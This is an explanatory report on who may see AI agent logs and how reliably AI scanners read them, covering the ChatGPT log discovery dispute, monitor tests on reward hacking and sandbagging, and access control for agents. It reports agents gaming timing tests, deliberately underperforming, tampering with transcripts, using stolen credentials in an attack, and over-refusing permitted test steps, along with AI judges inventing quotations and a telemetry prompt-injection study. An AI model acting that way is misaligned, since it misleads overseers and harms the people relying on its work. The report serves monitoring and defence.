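Adding noise works well for estimating rates. If the 600 cases come from a million users, the noised rate lies between 0.057% and 0.063%. Reading a random sample of 10,000 sessions would give a much wider range. But adding noise doesn't correct errors in the original count. If the company's search missed 400 other cases, the noised answer would still be close to 600.

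The method does not work for investigating a single event. Suppose an investigator asks how many customers received a refund on order 5512, and the true answer is either 0 or 1. If both are equally likely beforehand, the investigator's best guess after seeing the noised answer will be right about 52% of the time, compared with 50% without it. A larger ε would make the guess more accurate but weaken the privacy protection. Even an exact answer would not explain why the agent issued the refund.

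Heavy users may have thousands of sessions. If one user can add up to ten to the count, the noise must be ten times larger, which widens the range around 600 to between 300 and 900. The custodian can avoid this by counting users instead of sessions.

Repeated questions also weaken the protection. Someone who asks the same question 100 times and averages the answers reduces the typical error from about 14 to 1.4. The ε values add up, so 100 answers at 0.1 give a total of 10, at which the guarantee provides almost no protection. Custodians therefore set a total "privacy budget" and stop answering when the requester has used it up.

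### Consent attached to each trace

Users can also decide whether their text enters the log. *Pegasus AI Studio* (Thareja, Rynge and colleagues, 2026) describes a web service that lets scientists use AI agents to write and run large computations on shared machines. For every user, the service records metrics such as tokens used and the duration of tool calls, as well as whether a failed computation later succeeded. It keeps prompts, responses and the details passed to tools only for users who opt in.

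An introductory tour asks each user to consent or refuse, with neither answer selected in advance. If the software can't read the setting, it assumes that the user has refused. Every span carries the choice as an attribute. A collector checks this attribute before storing a trace and removes the content from any trace that lacks consent. This check is meant to work even if an agent is still running with the user's previous setting.

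Users of this service decide whether to record content, a choice that OpenTelemetry's conventions leave to the deployer. The service also removes bearer tokens (a common kind of access token) from prompts before they reach the model. The published case studies tested other aspects of the system, such as agents' ability to repair failed computations, and did not measure how often the filter lets text through by mistake.

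Asking users for consent to share their logs works better for improving a service than for investigating misconduct, because someone who plans to misuse an agent is unlikely to opt in. Users also can't consent for the people they write about. If a customer mentions a pharmacist in an email to a lamp shop, the customer could agree to share the email, but the pharmacist would have no say.

### The ChatGPT logs in court

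Courts have had to decide how much of other people's conversations a litigant may see. The New York Times sued OpenAI and Microsoft in December 2023 over the use of its articles, and other publishers joined. The publishers wanted ChatGPT's logs because these might show the chatbot reproducing articles. OpenAI says its use of the articles was fair use, which US copyright law permits without the owner's consent.

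The parties first fought over preserving the logs. In January 2025, the court refused to make OpenAI keep everything. In May, Magistrate Judge Ona Wang ordered OpenAI to stop deleting chats, and District Judge Sidney Stein upheld her order in June. According to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Fails To Pare Back Order To Preserve User Data* (2025), Stein thought it permissible to infer that some users would delete chats because they had used ChatGPT to infringe copyright. OpenAI's duty to keep newly deleted chats ended that September, but it still had to retain what it had already set aside.

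The parties next disputed the size of the sample. The publishers proposed 1.4 billion conversations, later asked for 120 million, and then accepted OpenAI's offer of 20 million. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI to Appeal Ruling to Turn Over ChatGPT User Logs* (2025) reports that the sample covered December 2022 to November 2024 and excluded business, education and API customers.

The two sides then disagreed about how much of the sample the publishers could see. OpenAI wanted to search it for the publishers' articles and hand over only the matches, with classifier labels instead of text for everything else. It cited an estimate by the publishers and their expert that 0.001% to 0.006% of conversations were relevant, which would be 200 to 1,200 of the 20 million. News Plaintiffs (2025) denied having conceded that the rest were irrelevant, and pointed to OpenAI's research on how many people use ChatGPT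 to look up the kinds of information newspapers publish.

The low estimate helps explain why the sample had to be so large. If only 0.001% of conversations reproduce an article, a sample of one million would contain about ten that do, too few to estimate the rate precisely. A sample of 20 million would contain about 200, but finding them would not necessarily require anyone to read the other 19,999,800.

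Wang ordered OpenAI to produce the whole de-identified sample in November 2025, and in December she refused to reconsider. She found that conversations containing no articles could still be relevant to OpenAI's fair use defence. According to Data Privacy and Security Insider's *When Chats Become Evidence* (2026), she relied on three safeguards for users: the reduction from tens of billions of logs to 20 million, the de-identification, and a court order restricting the use of the evidence.

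Stein upheld the decision on 5 January 2026, as Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Must Turn Over 20 Million ChatGPT Logs, Judge Affirms* (2026) reports. OpenAI had compared its users to people whose phone calls the government had wiretapped. Stein thought the users' privacy interest was weaker because they had given their conversations to OpenAI voluntarily. He also found no precedent requiring a court to choose the least burdensome way of sharing evidence.

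OpenAI added extra layers to an AI redaction tool and produced the sample on 15 December with more than 19 billion redactions, or nearly a thousand per conversation. Wang called the result "unusable", and OpenAI supplied a less redacted version on 22 January, a week before evidence gathering ended. The News Plaintiffs say that even this version hid many of their own names and web domains, which they needed for their searches.

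In March 2026, Wang ordered OpenAI to hand over another 88 million conversations. According to Bloomberg Law's *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President's Diary in IP Suit* (2026), they dated from before OpenAI installed a filter to stop ChatGPT from reproducing protected text. Whitford and Rubenfeld (2026) report in *OpenAI must produce millions more ChatGPT conversations in US copyright cases* that she left the parties to discuss privacy protections in a confidential settlement conference.

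In July, the publishers asked the court to penalise OpenAI. They allege that it deleted or compressed billions of conversations, replaced more than a million in the sample because it had deleted the originals, and hid its ability to search the logs. They want the court to bar OpenAI from relying on the sample and to find that ChatGPT substantially reproduced their work. Their lawyer, Steven Lieberman, accused OpenAI of "hiding and destroying evidence" (O'Brien and Noveck, 2026, *News outlets urge a judge to sanction OpenAI*).

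OpenAI denies breaking the preservation order or misstating what it could search, according to Moreno (2026) in *OpenAI Fights Sanctions Bid In News Copyright MDL*. MLex's *OpenAI says news outlets' sanctions motion seeks to 'rewrite history'* (2026) reports that OpenAI accuses the publishers of trying to avoid proving their case. The request for sanctions appears to be undecided. Rijo (2026) reports in *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times* that on 2 November the publishers were also still waiting for a ruling on summary judgment, which could settle some or all of the case without a trial.

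### Keeping logs under the GDPR

In the European Union, a company with a duty to keep logs must also comply with the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which requires a legal ground for holding personal data. The company may collect only the data its purpose requires, must delete the data when it no longer needs them, and may not reuse them for an incompatible purpose.

The AI Act's requirement to keep logs of high-risk systems for at least six months gives companies one legal ground for keeping personal data in them, because the GDPR lets a company process data to meet a legal obligation. If a job applicant asks the supplier of a tool that ranks applicants to erase their data, the supplier can refuse for the log entries that the AI Act requires it to keep. It can't use the same duty to justify storing every applicant's full CV in the log for ten years. The six-month minimum does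 not apply where EU data protection law provides otherwise.

Article 12 of the AI Act is so general that it is hard to decide which entries must be logged. A supplier might log more than the GDPR allows or less than the AI Act requires.

If the lamp shop has no legal duty to keep logs, it needs another legal ground for keeping them, such as its legitimate interest in settling disputes and preventing fraud. It must weigh that interest against its customers' privacy. It could reasonably keep the amount and approval of each refund for its accounts, and delete the emails once the time for complaints has passed.

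Giving the log to an outside auditor is a further use, and the shop has to justify it separately. But the GDPR treats scientific research and statistics as compatible with the original purpose if there are suitable safeguards. A valid demand from an authority creates a separate legal obligation.

If a company replaces the names in a log with codes that it can reverse, the GDPR still applies to the company's use of that log. In September 2025, the EU's Court of Justice held that the same data might not count as personal data for a recipient with no realistic way to identify anyone. That could make it easier to give researchers coded extracts. But the text of a conversation may itself let them identify someone, as the email about the pharmacist would.

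### Is confidentiality an excuse?

In their November 2025 letter, the News Plaintiffs called OpenAI's concern for its users "simply a pretext" for withholding evidence. Their strongest support came later, from an OpenAI employee's testimony, which they say showed that the company had assembled 78 million de-identified conversations by June 2023. Yet in 2025 OpenAI told the court that de-identifying 20 million would take weeks, and then redacted them so heavily that the publishers could not use them. In another copyright case, Anthropic had offered to produce a sample of five million conversations.

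The allegations, if true, show that OpenAI exaggerated the difficulty of sharing the logs, but not that the conversations were harmless to share. Wang accepted that the privacy concerns were sincere, even as she ruled against OpenAI. The New York Times itself claimed reporters' privilege over its staff's chats with OpenAI's models, and Wang refused to make the newspaper hand them over. A user who had asked ChatGPT about a confidential source would have had a similar interest in keeping the chat private, but no lawyer represented that user in the case.

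Victims, their families and the government of British Columbia are suing OpenAI in California over a mass shooting in Tumbler Ridge, a town in the province. OpenAI asked the court to seal the attacker's conversations with ChatGPT. Judge Jacqueline Scott Corley refused on 3 December 2026 because OpenAI had not given specific and compelling reasons, according to CityNews' *U.S. judge orders release of Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT conversations* (2026).

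OpenAI had cited the Canadian police investigation and the province's privacy law as grounds for secrecy. But the police had not asked for secrecy, the province opposed it, and much of the material was already public. Corley allowed the parties to redact practical guidance on making explosives and other weapons, as the plaintiffs had requested. Infobae's *Una jueza de California rechazó ocultar las conversaciones de ChatGPT* (2026) reports that the only other redaction was one person's name, and that the rest was due on the public record on 8 December.

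The central question in that case is how ChatGPT responded to one troubled user, so neither a summary of grouped conversations nor a count with random noise added could replace the text. The publishers, by contrast, mostly needed to know how often ChatGPT copied articles and to see examples. They could have obtained both with less exposure if they could have run their own code on the full sample, then read the matches and a random selection of the rest to check for misses. OpenAI's proposal came close to this, but the publishers had reason to distrust a search that OpenAI controlled.

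Corley could examine the disputed passages one by one, which nobody could do with 19 billion redactions. A neutral reader with access to the original text could instead check 1,000 of them, chosen at random. If 300 turned out to hide nothing sensitive, between about 27% and 33% of all the redactions would probably be unnecessary, and the court could order OpenAI to redo them. METR's right to dispute Anthropic's redactions in public is weaker, because METR can draw attention to a bad redaction but cannot restore the missing text.

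## How reliable is an AI that reads logs for people?

A neutral reader can check 1,000 redactions by hand, but a single agent transcript can be too long for anyone to read. According to METR, many transcripts in the Hugging Face investigation were millions of tokens long. Five million tokens of English is roughly 3.75 million words, which would take about 250 hours to read at 250 words a minute. If all 1,300 transcripts were that long, one person would need about 200 working years to read them. Investigators therefore leave most of the reading to AI scanners and then have to decide how much to trust the results.

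### How to build and test a scanner

Dubois and colleagues, most of whom work at the UK AI Security Institute, divide the work into seven steps. Their worked example is a cybersecurity test in which agents scored worse than expected:

1. **Define the purpose.** The researchers wanted to know whether something had gone wrong with the test.
2. **Prepare the logs.** They collected 1,247 transcripts from four models and left out unfinished runs.
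3. **Explore.** They read some low-scoring transcripts and saw agents refuse steps as "too dangerous" or stop halfway. A search for words such as "sorry" and "dangerous" missed refusals in other words.
4. **Refine the question.** They now asked how many failures were refusals, and defined four categories: no refusal, partial, indirect (the agent avoids the task without saying so) and critical (it refuses throughout).
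5. **Write the scanner.** A language model read each whole transcript, because an agent may refuse at first and comply later. In early trials the model sometimes carried on with the cybersecurity task instead of grading it, so the researchers made its job clearer in the instructions.
6. **Validate.** A researcher labelled 400 samples by hand and compared them with the scanner's answers.
7. **Use the results.** The researchers could then count refusals for each model or rerun the affected tasks.

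The scanner chose the right category for 99.0% of the samples. Its F1 score was 0.998 out of 1 on the simpler question of whether the agent had refused at all. F1 combines precision (the share of flags that are right) with recall (the share of real cases caught). The paper names both GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4 as the model it tested, so it is unclear which one produced these scores.

In some of the remaining errors, the agent had given up and claimed that the task was impossible. The researchers widened their definition of indirect refusal to cover this, then ran the scanner against the same labels again. Testing a scanner on the same examples used to adjust it tends to make it look better than it is, so the final measurement should use fresh transcripts. Refusals are also fairly easy to recognise, and few scanners for subtler behaviour will come close to 99%.

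Dubois and colleagues advise having people label some transcripts the scanner did not flag, because its flags alone don't show what it missed. The labellers should not see the scanner's answers. If the model behind the scanner changes, someone has to validate the scanner again.

A scanner can also pass on common categories and fail on rare ones. *Faithful Where It Can Be Checked* (2026) tested four models against human coders before using models to label 17,930 turns of conversation between people and an AI agent. One model failed on the two rarest categories, which both required judging whether an idea had come from the person or the agent. A more capable model qualified for both, so the study used it alongside the first. A single accuracy figure could have hidden the failure, because if only one transcript in 1,000 contains a behaviour, a scanner that never flags anything is 99.9% accurate.

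### Why most flags can be wrong

As the earlier example of a million sessions showed, most of a scanner's flags can be wrong when the behaviour is rare. Suppose the scanner again catches 90% of the 1,000 unauthorised deletions, but wrongly flags 1% of the other transcripts instead of 0.5%:

- Real cases flagged: 0.90 × 1,000 = 900
- False alarms: 0.01 × 999,000 = 9,990
- Share of flags that are right: 900 ÷ 10,890 = about 8%

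If 10% of the transcripts contained a deletion, the same scanner would flag 90,000 real cases and raise 9,000 false alarms, so 91% of its flags would be right. A scanner's precision on a test set is therefore a poor guide to its precision on live records unless the behaviour is about as common in both.

A second scanner can read only the 10,890 flagged transcripts and discard some of the false alarms. The benefit depends on whether it makes the same mistakes as the first. In this table, the second scanner again keeps 90% of the real cases:

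| | Real cases | False alarms | Flags that are right | Time to check every flag by hand |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First scanner alone | 900 | 9,990 | 8% | 545 hours |
| With a second scanner that keeps 1% of the false alarms | 810 | 100 | 89% | 46 hours |
| With a second scanner that keeps 30% of the false alarms | 810 | 2,997 | 21% | 190 hours |

The 1% figure optimistically assumes that the two scanners' mistakes are unrelated. If one model wrongly flags a harmless transcript, another may well do the same. Either way, the two scanners together miss 190 of the 1,000 real cases, and checking the flagged transcripts will not find them.

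The last column allows three minutes per flag, which is realistic only if the scanner points to the relevant passage. For this reason, Dubois and colleagues recommend requiring a citation. But a model can make up the evidence it cites. In early runs for *Towards a Risk Assessment of Malicious Skill Files in Coding Agents* (2026), one of three AI judges invented supporting quotations for most of the successful attacks it reported. A simple program can check whether a quotation appears in the transcript, though a person may still have to decide whether it supports the flag.

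A requester who needs only the overall rate can correct for the scanner's errors with a formula that Rogan and Gladen published in 1978. According to *Catching One in Five* (2026), researchers have only very recently begun to apply it to AI judges:

true rate = (share flagged − false-alarm rate) ÷ (recall − false-alarm rate)

In the example, this gives (0.01089 − 0.01) ÷ (0.90 − 0.01) = 0.001, or 0.1%, which is the true rate. But the formula needs very accurate error rates when the behaviour is rare. If the test set had given a false-alarm rate of 0.9% instead of 1%, the result would be 0.21%, more than double the true rate. At 1.1%, the result would be negative. To measure a 1% false-alarm rate to within 0.1 percentage points with 95% confidence, people would have to label about 38,000 harmless transcripts. Checking a few hundred flags by hand, as the regulator did in the earlier example,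 takes much less work.

### MALT, a set of transcripts with known answers

Measuring a scanner's errors requires transcripts whose contents are already known. In October 2025, METR released MALT, a dataset of 10,919 agent transcripts from 21 models working on 403 tasks, mostly in software and research. People reviewed 2,690 of the transcripts and found that 1,014 were harmless and 1,676 contained some behaviour of interest.

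METR presumes that the other 8,229 transcripts are harmless but estimates that about 6% of those labels, or nearly 500, are wrong. A perfect monitor would flag the mislabeled transcripts and appear to have a 6% false-alarm rate, so METR tested its monitors only on the reviewed transcripts.

The tests covered reward hacking, where an agent gets a good score by exploiting the task in an unintended way, and sandbagging, where it deliberately performs below its ability. Each monitor read a transcript in pieces and gave a suspicion score from 0 to 10 with a reason.

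METR reports the results as AUROC, the probability that a monitor scores a randomly chosen bad run above a randomly chosen harmless one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. The best monitors reached 0.96 for reward hacking and 0.91 for sandbagging. METR thought its staff could handle a false-alarm rate of about 5% during an evaluation, and at that rate the best monitors caught 87% of the reward hacking and 78% of the sandbagging.

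These rates suit an evaluation with a few hundred runs. In a million transcripts with 1,000 cases of reward hacking, they would produce 870 correct flags and 49,950 false alarms, so fewer than 2% of the flags would be correct.

Hiding the agent's chain of thought had little effect on the detection of reward hacking, which usually leaves signs in the code, but it made sandbagging (deliberate underperformance) noticeably harder to detect. An auditor whose log extract omits the chain of thought is therefore likely to miss more sandbagging.

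Some failures were basic. One agent was told to make a program run faster but instead interfered with how the test measured time, and a comment in its own code called this a trick. The monitor gave the run a suspicion score of 0 and wrote that the agent had not tampered with timers. Monitors also gave few scores between the two extremes, which makes it hard to catch slightly more cases by accepting slightly more false alarms.

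The results may overstate how well monitors work. MALT has only 103 unprompted examples of reward hacking, and METR produced the sandbagging runs largely by instructing Claude 3.7 Sonnet to underperform. Another model then edited the reasoning to remove references to the instruction. METR warns that these examples are often obvious and that some sandbagging may leave no sign in any single transcript. But METR did little to tune the monitors, and newer models have since overtaken GPT-5, the best monitor it tested. Agents have also become more capable, so it is hard to say whether detection has become easier.

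### Mistakes that AI readers make

*AutoMonitor-Bench* (Yang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) gave 22 models 1,505 pairs of responses to the same tasks, with one harmless response and one containing misbehaviour in each pair. Models that missed fewer bad cases generally raised more false alarms. A small open model trained on 153,581 examples for the study improved mainly at spotting misbehaviour similar to what it had seen in training. A scanner trained to find unauthorised deletions may therefore be little better than an untrained one at finding invented refund codes.

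An AI is less reliable at reading long logs when the evidence is spread across the whole run. *SWE-MISBEHAVIOR* (2026) compared the verdicts of AI judges on 200 samples from coding agents with the majority view of three people who labelled each sample. The AI judges agreed strongly with people about whether an agent had damaged its environment or used up its resources. They struggled to tell whether it had followed its instructions, because that meant tracking every action from start to finish.

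An AI that reads logs can miss faults in a run that ends with the right answer. *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree* (2026) cites a study by Mohammadi in which AI judges found only 45% of the faults in such runs. These runs can still be harmful, as the repair experiment in *Agent System Operations* showed.

AI judges also tend to accept an agent's account of its own work. *OmniStepBench* (2026) had a second model review suspicious cases in which a judge had given an agent credit. In that model's judgement, the record did not support the credit in 143 cases, often because the judge had mistaken plausible text for a completed action. In the lamp shop, a scanner with this weakness would read "I have refunded your €40" and conclude that the agent had paid the refund, even if the log contained no payment.

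*Judge Reliability Harness* (2026) reports that changes in formatting reduced AI judges' reliability more than semantic changes did. Agent frameworks write their logs in different formats, so a requester should validate a scanner again before using it on another company's records.

Some apparent errors are disagreements about what counts as a fault. *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* compared several reviews that looked for badly specified tasks among 50 customer-service tasks for a fictional airline. A manual review flagged 25. Claude Sonnet 4.5 flagged 24 of those and nine others, and GPT-5 flagged 23 of them and 12 others. A separate review by Amazon AGI agreed with the manual review on 41 of the 50 tasks, one more than Sonnet did. When careful reviewers disagree about almost a fifth of the cases, nobody can measure a scanner's accuracy to within a few per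 cent.

### The analysis agents in the Hugging Face investigation

METR's own investigation was a much harder test of AI readers. METR and Redwood Research ran analysis agents on GPT-5.6 Sol, often in groups where one agent managed many others. In each of the twelve scans, the model listed relevant entries from every part of every transcript, explained them and rated their importance from 1 to 5. Another agent then read the highest-rated entries and a random sample of the rest, and wrote up its conclusions.

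The investigators had more transcripts than they could read, so they delegated the reading to AI agents, which produced well over a thousand pages of analysis. The investigators tried to check this analysis, but the agents' reports were often hard to follow and did not always highlight the most important findings. For three of the scans, including one on how the attackers evaded security checks, the investigators did not have time to read and use much of the final analysis.

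One analysis agent left a large amount of data out of an early chart, and another reported differences between two sets of transcripts that did not exist. Many claims from an open-ended search for interesting behaviour did not hold up. The results also depended heavily on how a scan was worded. One scan found that at least 20% of the agents were clearly interested in tampering with their transcripts, while earlier scans with looser criteria gave a figure of around 50%.

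The analysis agents also tended to adopt the viewpoint of the agent they were reading about. In one case, an attacking agent used stolen credentials to submit a malicious change to a private Hugging Face repository under a harmless-sounding description. The analysis agent's account did not make clear that this was malicious and deceptive. METR had a second analysis agent review the case, and it suggested that the first agent might have *overstated* the problem, partly because the other attackers had approved the change.

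In an article carried by The Indian Express, Hjalmar Wijk, METR's chief scientist, said the AI analysis was above all "very credulous". The attackers' code words, such as "poisoned", also confused the AI. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research pointed out that no single AI could read all the data, so each could form a wrong impression from its part and pass it on.

METR had no safeguard against deliberate deception by its analysis agents. GPT-5.6 Sol had knowingly taken part in forbidden activity during the incident, and METR worried that reading about agents working together could encourage the model to side with them. METR noticed no lies but is not confident it would have detected any.

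These weaknesses matter more when METR reports that something is absent from the logs, because a person can't check that as easily as a report that something is there. When a scan reports that an agent falsified an entry, a person can check the transcript. One scan returned ten cases of agents considering whether to alert a human, and on inspection only three to six were real. But METR's finding that agents rarely reasoned about deceiving people depends on an AI reader that missed the false entries in its first scan and tended to excuse the agents. METR accepts that stronger examples of such reasoning may exist.

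The test that traced 100 messages to their authors is more robust. If an analysis agent misses a message, the dataset looks less complete than it is, which makes METR's conclusion more cautious. OpenAI's more thorough search showed that agents did miss messages in the first version of the test.

### Should a model judge its own kind?

A common objection is that a model should not review other models' conduct, because it may favour models like itself, share their blind spots or collude with them.

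*Self-Attribution Bias* (Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues, 2026) provides the clearest evidence that models favour their own work. The researchers asked ten models to rate actions, such as changes to a program, either in the same conversation in which the model had produced the action or in a new conversation with the action pasted in. In one coding test, the ratings separated good changes from bad ones almost perfectly in a new conversation, with an AUROC of 0.99. The AUROC fell to 0.89 when the model rated its work immediately after producing it and to 0.92 when it did so one turn later.

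The effect could be drastic in individual cases. Claude Opus 4 sometimes rated the risk of a leak of confidential documents at 9 or 10 out of 10 in a new conversation, and at 0 when the leak appeared as its own action. Giving a model more room to reason did not reliably help. But only telling it that it had written the change usually shifted its rating by less than half a point out of ten.

A scanner that opens a stored transcript in a new conversation therefore avoids most of this bias, unlike an agent that reports on its own conduct after finishing a task. Khullar and colleagues also found that a monitor could perform very well when tested on another model's actions but much worse on its own, so a developer who relies on self-review should test it on the model's own actions. Their tasks were short, and the effect in transcripts with millions of tokens is unknown.

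Broader studies of self-preference disagree. *Extreme Self-Preference in Language Models* (2025) found that the bias largely persisted when the researchers told models to be neutral. *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (2026) argues that much of what looks like favouritism comes from uncertainty on hard questions. When the researchers allowed for this by comparing each model with judges of similar ability, the measured bias on a set of mathematics problems fell by almost 99%. But seven of eleven models still showed a significant preference for themselves on a multiple-choice test of general knowledge.

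For agent transcripts, *PADMÉ* (2026) found no consistent pattern in how accurately models judge their own runs. One model was 9.1 percentage points more accurate on its own runs, another was about equally accurate, and a third was 15.7 points less accurate. The differences mostly reflected how hard each model's runs were to judge, since the average accuracy of all 25 evaluators on those runs followed the same order.

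A reader from a different company should help more with blind spots and collusion, but models from different companies can still make the same mistakes. *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* reports that GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 both flagged 29 of the airline tasks. Given their overlap with the manual review, that review must have passed at least six of the 29. In *Who Guards the Benchmarks?* (2026), five models from three companies together found 83% of the known faults in a set of biology tasks, but all five missed the same ambiguous definition.

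If two scanners had the error rates in the earlier example and made unrelated mistakes, flagging everything that either one flagged would catch 99% of the real cases but raise the number of false alarms to nearly 20,000. *Towards a Risk Assessment of Malicious Skill Files in Coding Agents* instead uses the majority verdict of three models from different families and treats disagreement as a sign that a case is unclear. This is a sensible way to choose which transcripts people should read, as long as nobody treats agreement between the models as proof that their verdict is correct.

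METR responds to criticism of its AI readers by saying that the investigation would have been "completely infeasible" without them in the time it had. METR is plainly right about the volume of reading. It also concedes that a competent person with enough time would have avoided most of the errors. But its reply only justifies using an AI, not relying so heavily on a model that had taken part in the attack.

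OpenAI might well have refused to send the transcripts to a competitor's model. It could have avoided this problem by running an open-weight model on its own machines, as Hugging Face did when it analysed its logs. Such a model might have read the transcripts less accurately, but it would not have needed to repeat the whole investigation. Rereading 50 randomly chosen transcripts, about 4% of the material, could have shown whether GPT-5.6 Sol was describing the agents too favourably.

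Investigators can also test an AI reader by adding passages to the logs that people have already labelled, including some that show serious misconduct. A model that misses these is unreliable, whatever the reason. To avoid being caught, a deceptive model would have to guess which passages people had checked.

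## What may an AI system see when it requests logs itself?

In the Hugging Face investigation, people obtained the transcripts and had AI agents read them. An agent can also request records itself. An operations agent looking for the cause of a slow website might run a query, use the result to choose the next one, and end up reading records that nobody planned to show it. The custodian therefore needs rules for which records the agent may see and checks on how well it reads them.

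### Four kinds of AI requester

The benefits and dangers depend on why the agent wants the records:

| Requester | Benefit | Danger | Defensible grant | Type of access |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Operations agent diagnosing a fault | Finds causes quickly | Acts on false information in the logs | Read-only telemetry from the affected service until the incident ends | Direct within that service |
| Monitoring agent appointed by an overseer | Covers more runs than people can read | Sees many users' data, and the agents it monitors may mislead it | Read-only access to the runs it monitors, with the power to raise an alert | Direct if it searches the full log, hybrid if the custodian applies the overseer's rules |
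| Agent reading its own record | Corrects mistakes and recovers forgotten instructions | Learns what its overseers check | A read-only copy of its instructions, actions and results, without monitors' rules or scores | Hybrid if it can search the copy, indirect if it gets a summary |
| Agent acting for an outside party | Helps people who lack the time or skill to ask | Obtains or leaks more than that party should have | Records the party could see in person, for one stated purpose | Hybrid if the custodian runs its query, indirect if it gets a report |

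*Autonomous Multi-modal Agents for ITOps Observability* (Siddharth, Garai and colleagues, 2026) describes IBM operations agents that turn an engineer's plain-language question into queries over telemetry. One of the agents recommends which traces to discard to save storage, but asks the user before applying its recommendation. Without that safeguard, an agent could discard the evidence of its own mistakes, even by accident. Permission to read logs should therefore not include permission to change what the company keeps.

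There is also good reason to start with read-only access. The survey *Large Language Models for Agentic NetOps and AIOps* (Bilal, Crowcroft and colleagues, 2026) ranks operations agents from assistants that only read to systems that continually make changes and check the results. It found fairly strong evidence for agents that read and diagnose, but much less complete evidence for those that change a live system.

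A monitoring agent doesn't have to read every trace. *Efficient Auditing of Adversarial AI Agent Behavior from Agent Traces* (2026) describes a design in which simple rules check every trace and pass only suspicious ones to a language model. A rule can flag a sequence of actions, such as an agent reading sensitive data and then sending data out. This exposes less of users' text to the model, but the model never sees misconduct that the rules miss.

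An agent acting for an outsider could help people who have no other means of access. *When Agents Act Unwatched* (2026) warns that a complaints process can exclude people if it requires technical expertise, fluency in the dominant language or an account with the provider. It recommends that companies publish who may challenge an agent's action, what evidence they need, who reviews the challenge and what challengers can do if they cannot see the trace.

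### Who is asking, and for whom?

An agent's request should identify the agent, the person or organisation it acts for (its principal), the purpose, and how long access should last.

*AI Agent Authentication and Authorization* (Kasselman, Lombardo and colleagues, 2026), a draft submitted to the IETF, sets out how existing internet standards could support this. Every agent has a unique identifier and a credential that proves the identifier belongs to it. The credential must expire, preferably soon. The draft advises against fixed API keys, which do not show who is using them and tend to stay valid for a long time.

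The draft also says the language model must never have access to the credentials. The software around the model holds them, so the model cannot reveal them in response to a misleading log entry. An IETF working group has since adopted the work and replaced Kasselman and colleagues' text with its own version, which is still a draft and creates no legal duty.

If an agent reuses its user's login token, the log will show that the user read the records. *AI Identity* (2026) describes "on-behalf-of" tokens, which avoid this by naming the user and the agent separately.

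An agent may also pass part of its task to another agent. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026) requires that each new grant be no wider than the one before it:

K(i+1) ⊆ K(i)

Here K(i) is the set of permissions held at step i of the chain. If a customer lets an assistant read the refund status of one order, the assistant can pass on all or part of that permission, but cannot let a second agent read the customer's other orders. Each permission has its own expiry time. OAuth, the common standard for letting one application use another on a person's behalf, does not by itself enforce this limit on which permissions can be passed on.

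*Bounded Agents* (2026) points out that a record of who delegated to whom does not limit what each agent can do. It also warns that permissions that are harmless separately can be dangerous in combination. An agent allowed to read documents and send email can send a confidential document to a stranger, even though each action is within its permissions. An agent with access to sensitive logs should therefore not have an unrestricted way to send messages.

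An agent should see only records that its principal may see, that the stated purpose requires, and that the custodian allows agents to read. A custodian might reasonably withhold from an agent a record that it would show to a person. If the agent runs on a rented model, the model's vendor receives whatever the agent reads and may keep it for weeks.

### One request, step by step

Suppose the customer with the broken lamp received the email promising €40, but the money has not arrived a week later. The customer asks a personal AI assistant to find out why. A careful shop could handle the request like this:

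1. The assistant's software contacts the shop and proves its identity with a credential that expires within an hour.
2. The customer signs in to the shop and approves a request that names the assistant, order 5512, the purpose (a missing refund) and a limit of 15 minutes.
3. The shop checks what the customer may see. This includes the refund's status and the emails exchanged, but not the shop's instructions to its refund agent.
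4. The shop issues a read-only token for the refund's status and the reply sent to the customer. The token names both the customer and the assistant.
5. The assistant asks for every log entry about order 5512. A gateway checks the token and runs the query with the shop's own database password, which the assistant never receives.
6. The gateway returns the time, amount, result and reference number (R-77) of the payment, along with the reply. It leaves out the other four entries.
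7. The gateway records the read, and the token expires.

The access is hybrid because the assistant writes the query, and the shop runs it and filters the result. The assistant can now tell the customer to ask the bank about R-77.

The log entry for the read might contain:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Time | 09:15:03 |
| Agent | Customer's assistant, version 5.1 |
| On behalf of | The customer who placed order 5512 |
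| Purpose | Missing refund |
| Grant | G-204, read only, expires 09:28:00 |
| Query | All entries for order 5512 |
| Returned | Entries 4 and 6, some fields removed |
| Withheld | Entries 1, 2, 3 and 5 |

The query field is easy to omit. Zhao and colleagues note that the seven minimum audit fields in the IETF working group's draft include the action an agent requested but not details such as an email's recipient. If the shop's records had a similar gap, the shop would know that the assistant had read its log but not whose order it had looked up. The list of withheld entries lets an auditor check whether the shop is filtering out too much.

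*Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Shah and Kathrotia, 2026) argues that the software around the model should write such records, because the model may misreport what it read.

An assistant used by 5,000 customers could make 5,000 permitted reads and build up a detailed picture of the shop's business. Checks on individual requests would miss this, but recording reads also helps reveal it. Surapani and colleagues identify limits on such combined use as one of the main unsolved problems in authorising agents. The shop could set a daily limit for each assistant, but a limit low enough to offer much protection would block real customers.

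A grant may also need to end early, for instance if the customer's account is stolen. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (2026), a survey, covers systems that track revoked grants and shared limits while an agent works. Revoking a grant prevents further reads but cannot recover what the agent has already seen.

### Instructions hidden in logs

A good log preserves what outsiders sent, such as the name typed into a login form or the full text of an email. *Agentic Cloud Decoys* (2026) argues that anyone who gives such a log to a language model should treat the log as untrusted input. The model receives both its instructions and the log as text, so it may mistake an outsider's text for an instruction, which is a form of prompt injection.

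Surapani and colleagues describe prompt injection as a way to borrow authority. A stranger who has no right to change the shop's systems can try to do so through the operations agent, which may have that right. The possible damage therefore depends more on what the agent can do than on how cleverly the stranger writes.

In *When AIOps Become "AI Oops"*, Pasquini, Kornaropoulos and colleagues tested whether an outsider with no special access could mislead operations agents in this way. They used three simulated services (a social network, an online shop and a hotel booking site), two agent designs and two models, GPT-4o and GPT-4.1. They planted text in the services' telemetry that gave a plausible but false cause for a fault and suggested a harmful repair.

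The agents adopted the harmful repair in 90% of 180 trials. The rate was 96% for GPT-4o and 84% for GPT-4.1, both now old models. In a separate test, familiar injection phrases never worked, and the agent recognised more than half of them as malicious. The false diagnoses probably succeeded because they resembled the information an operations agent is supposed to look for.

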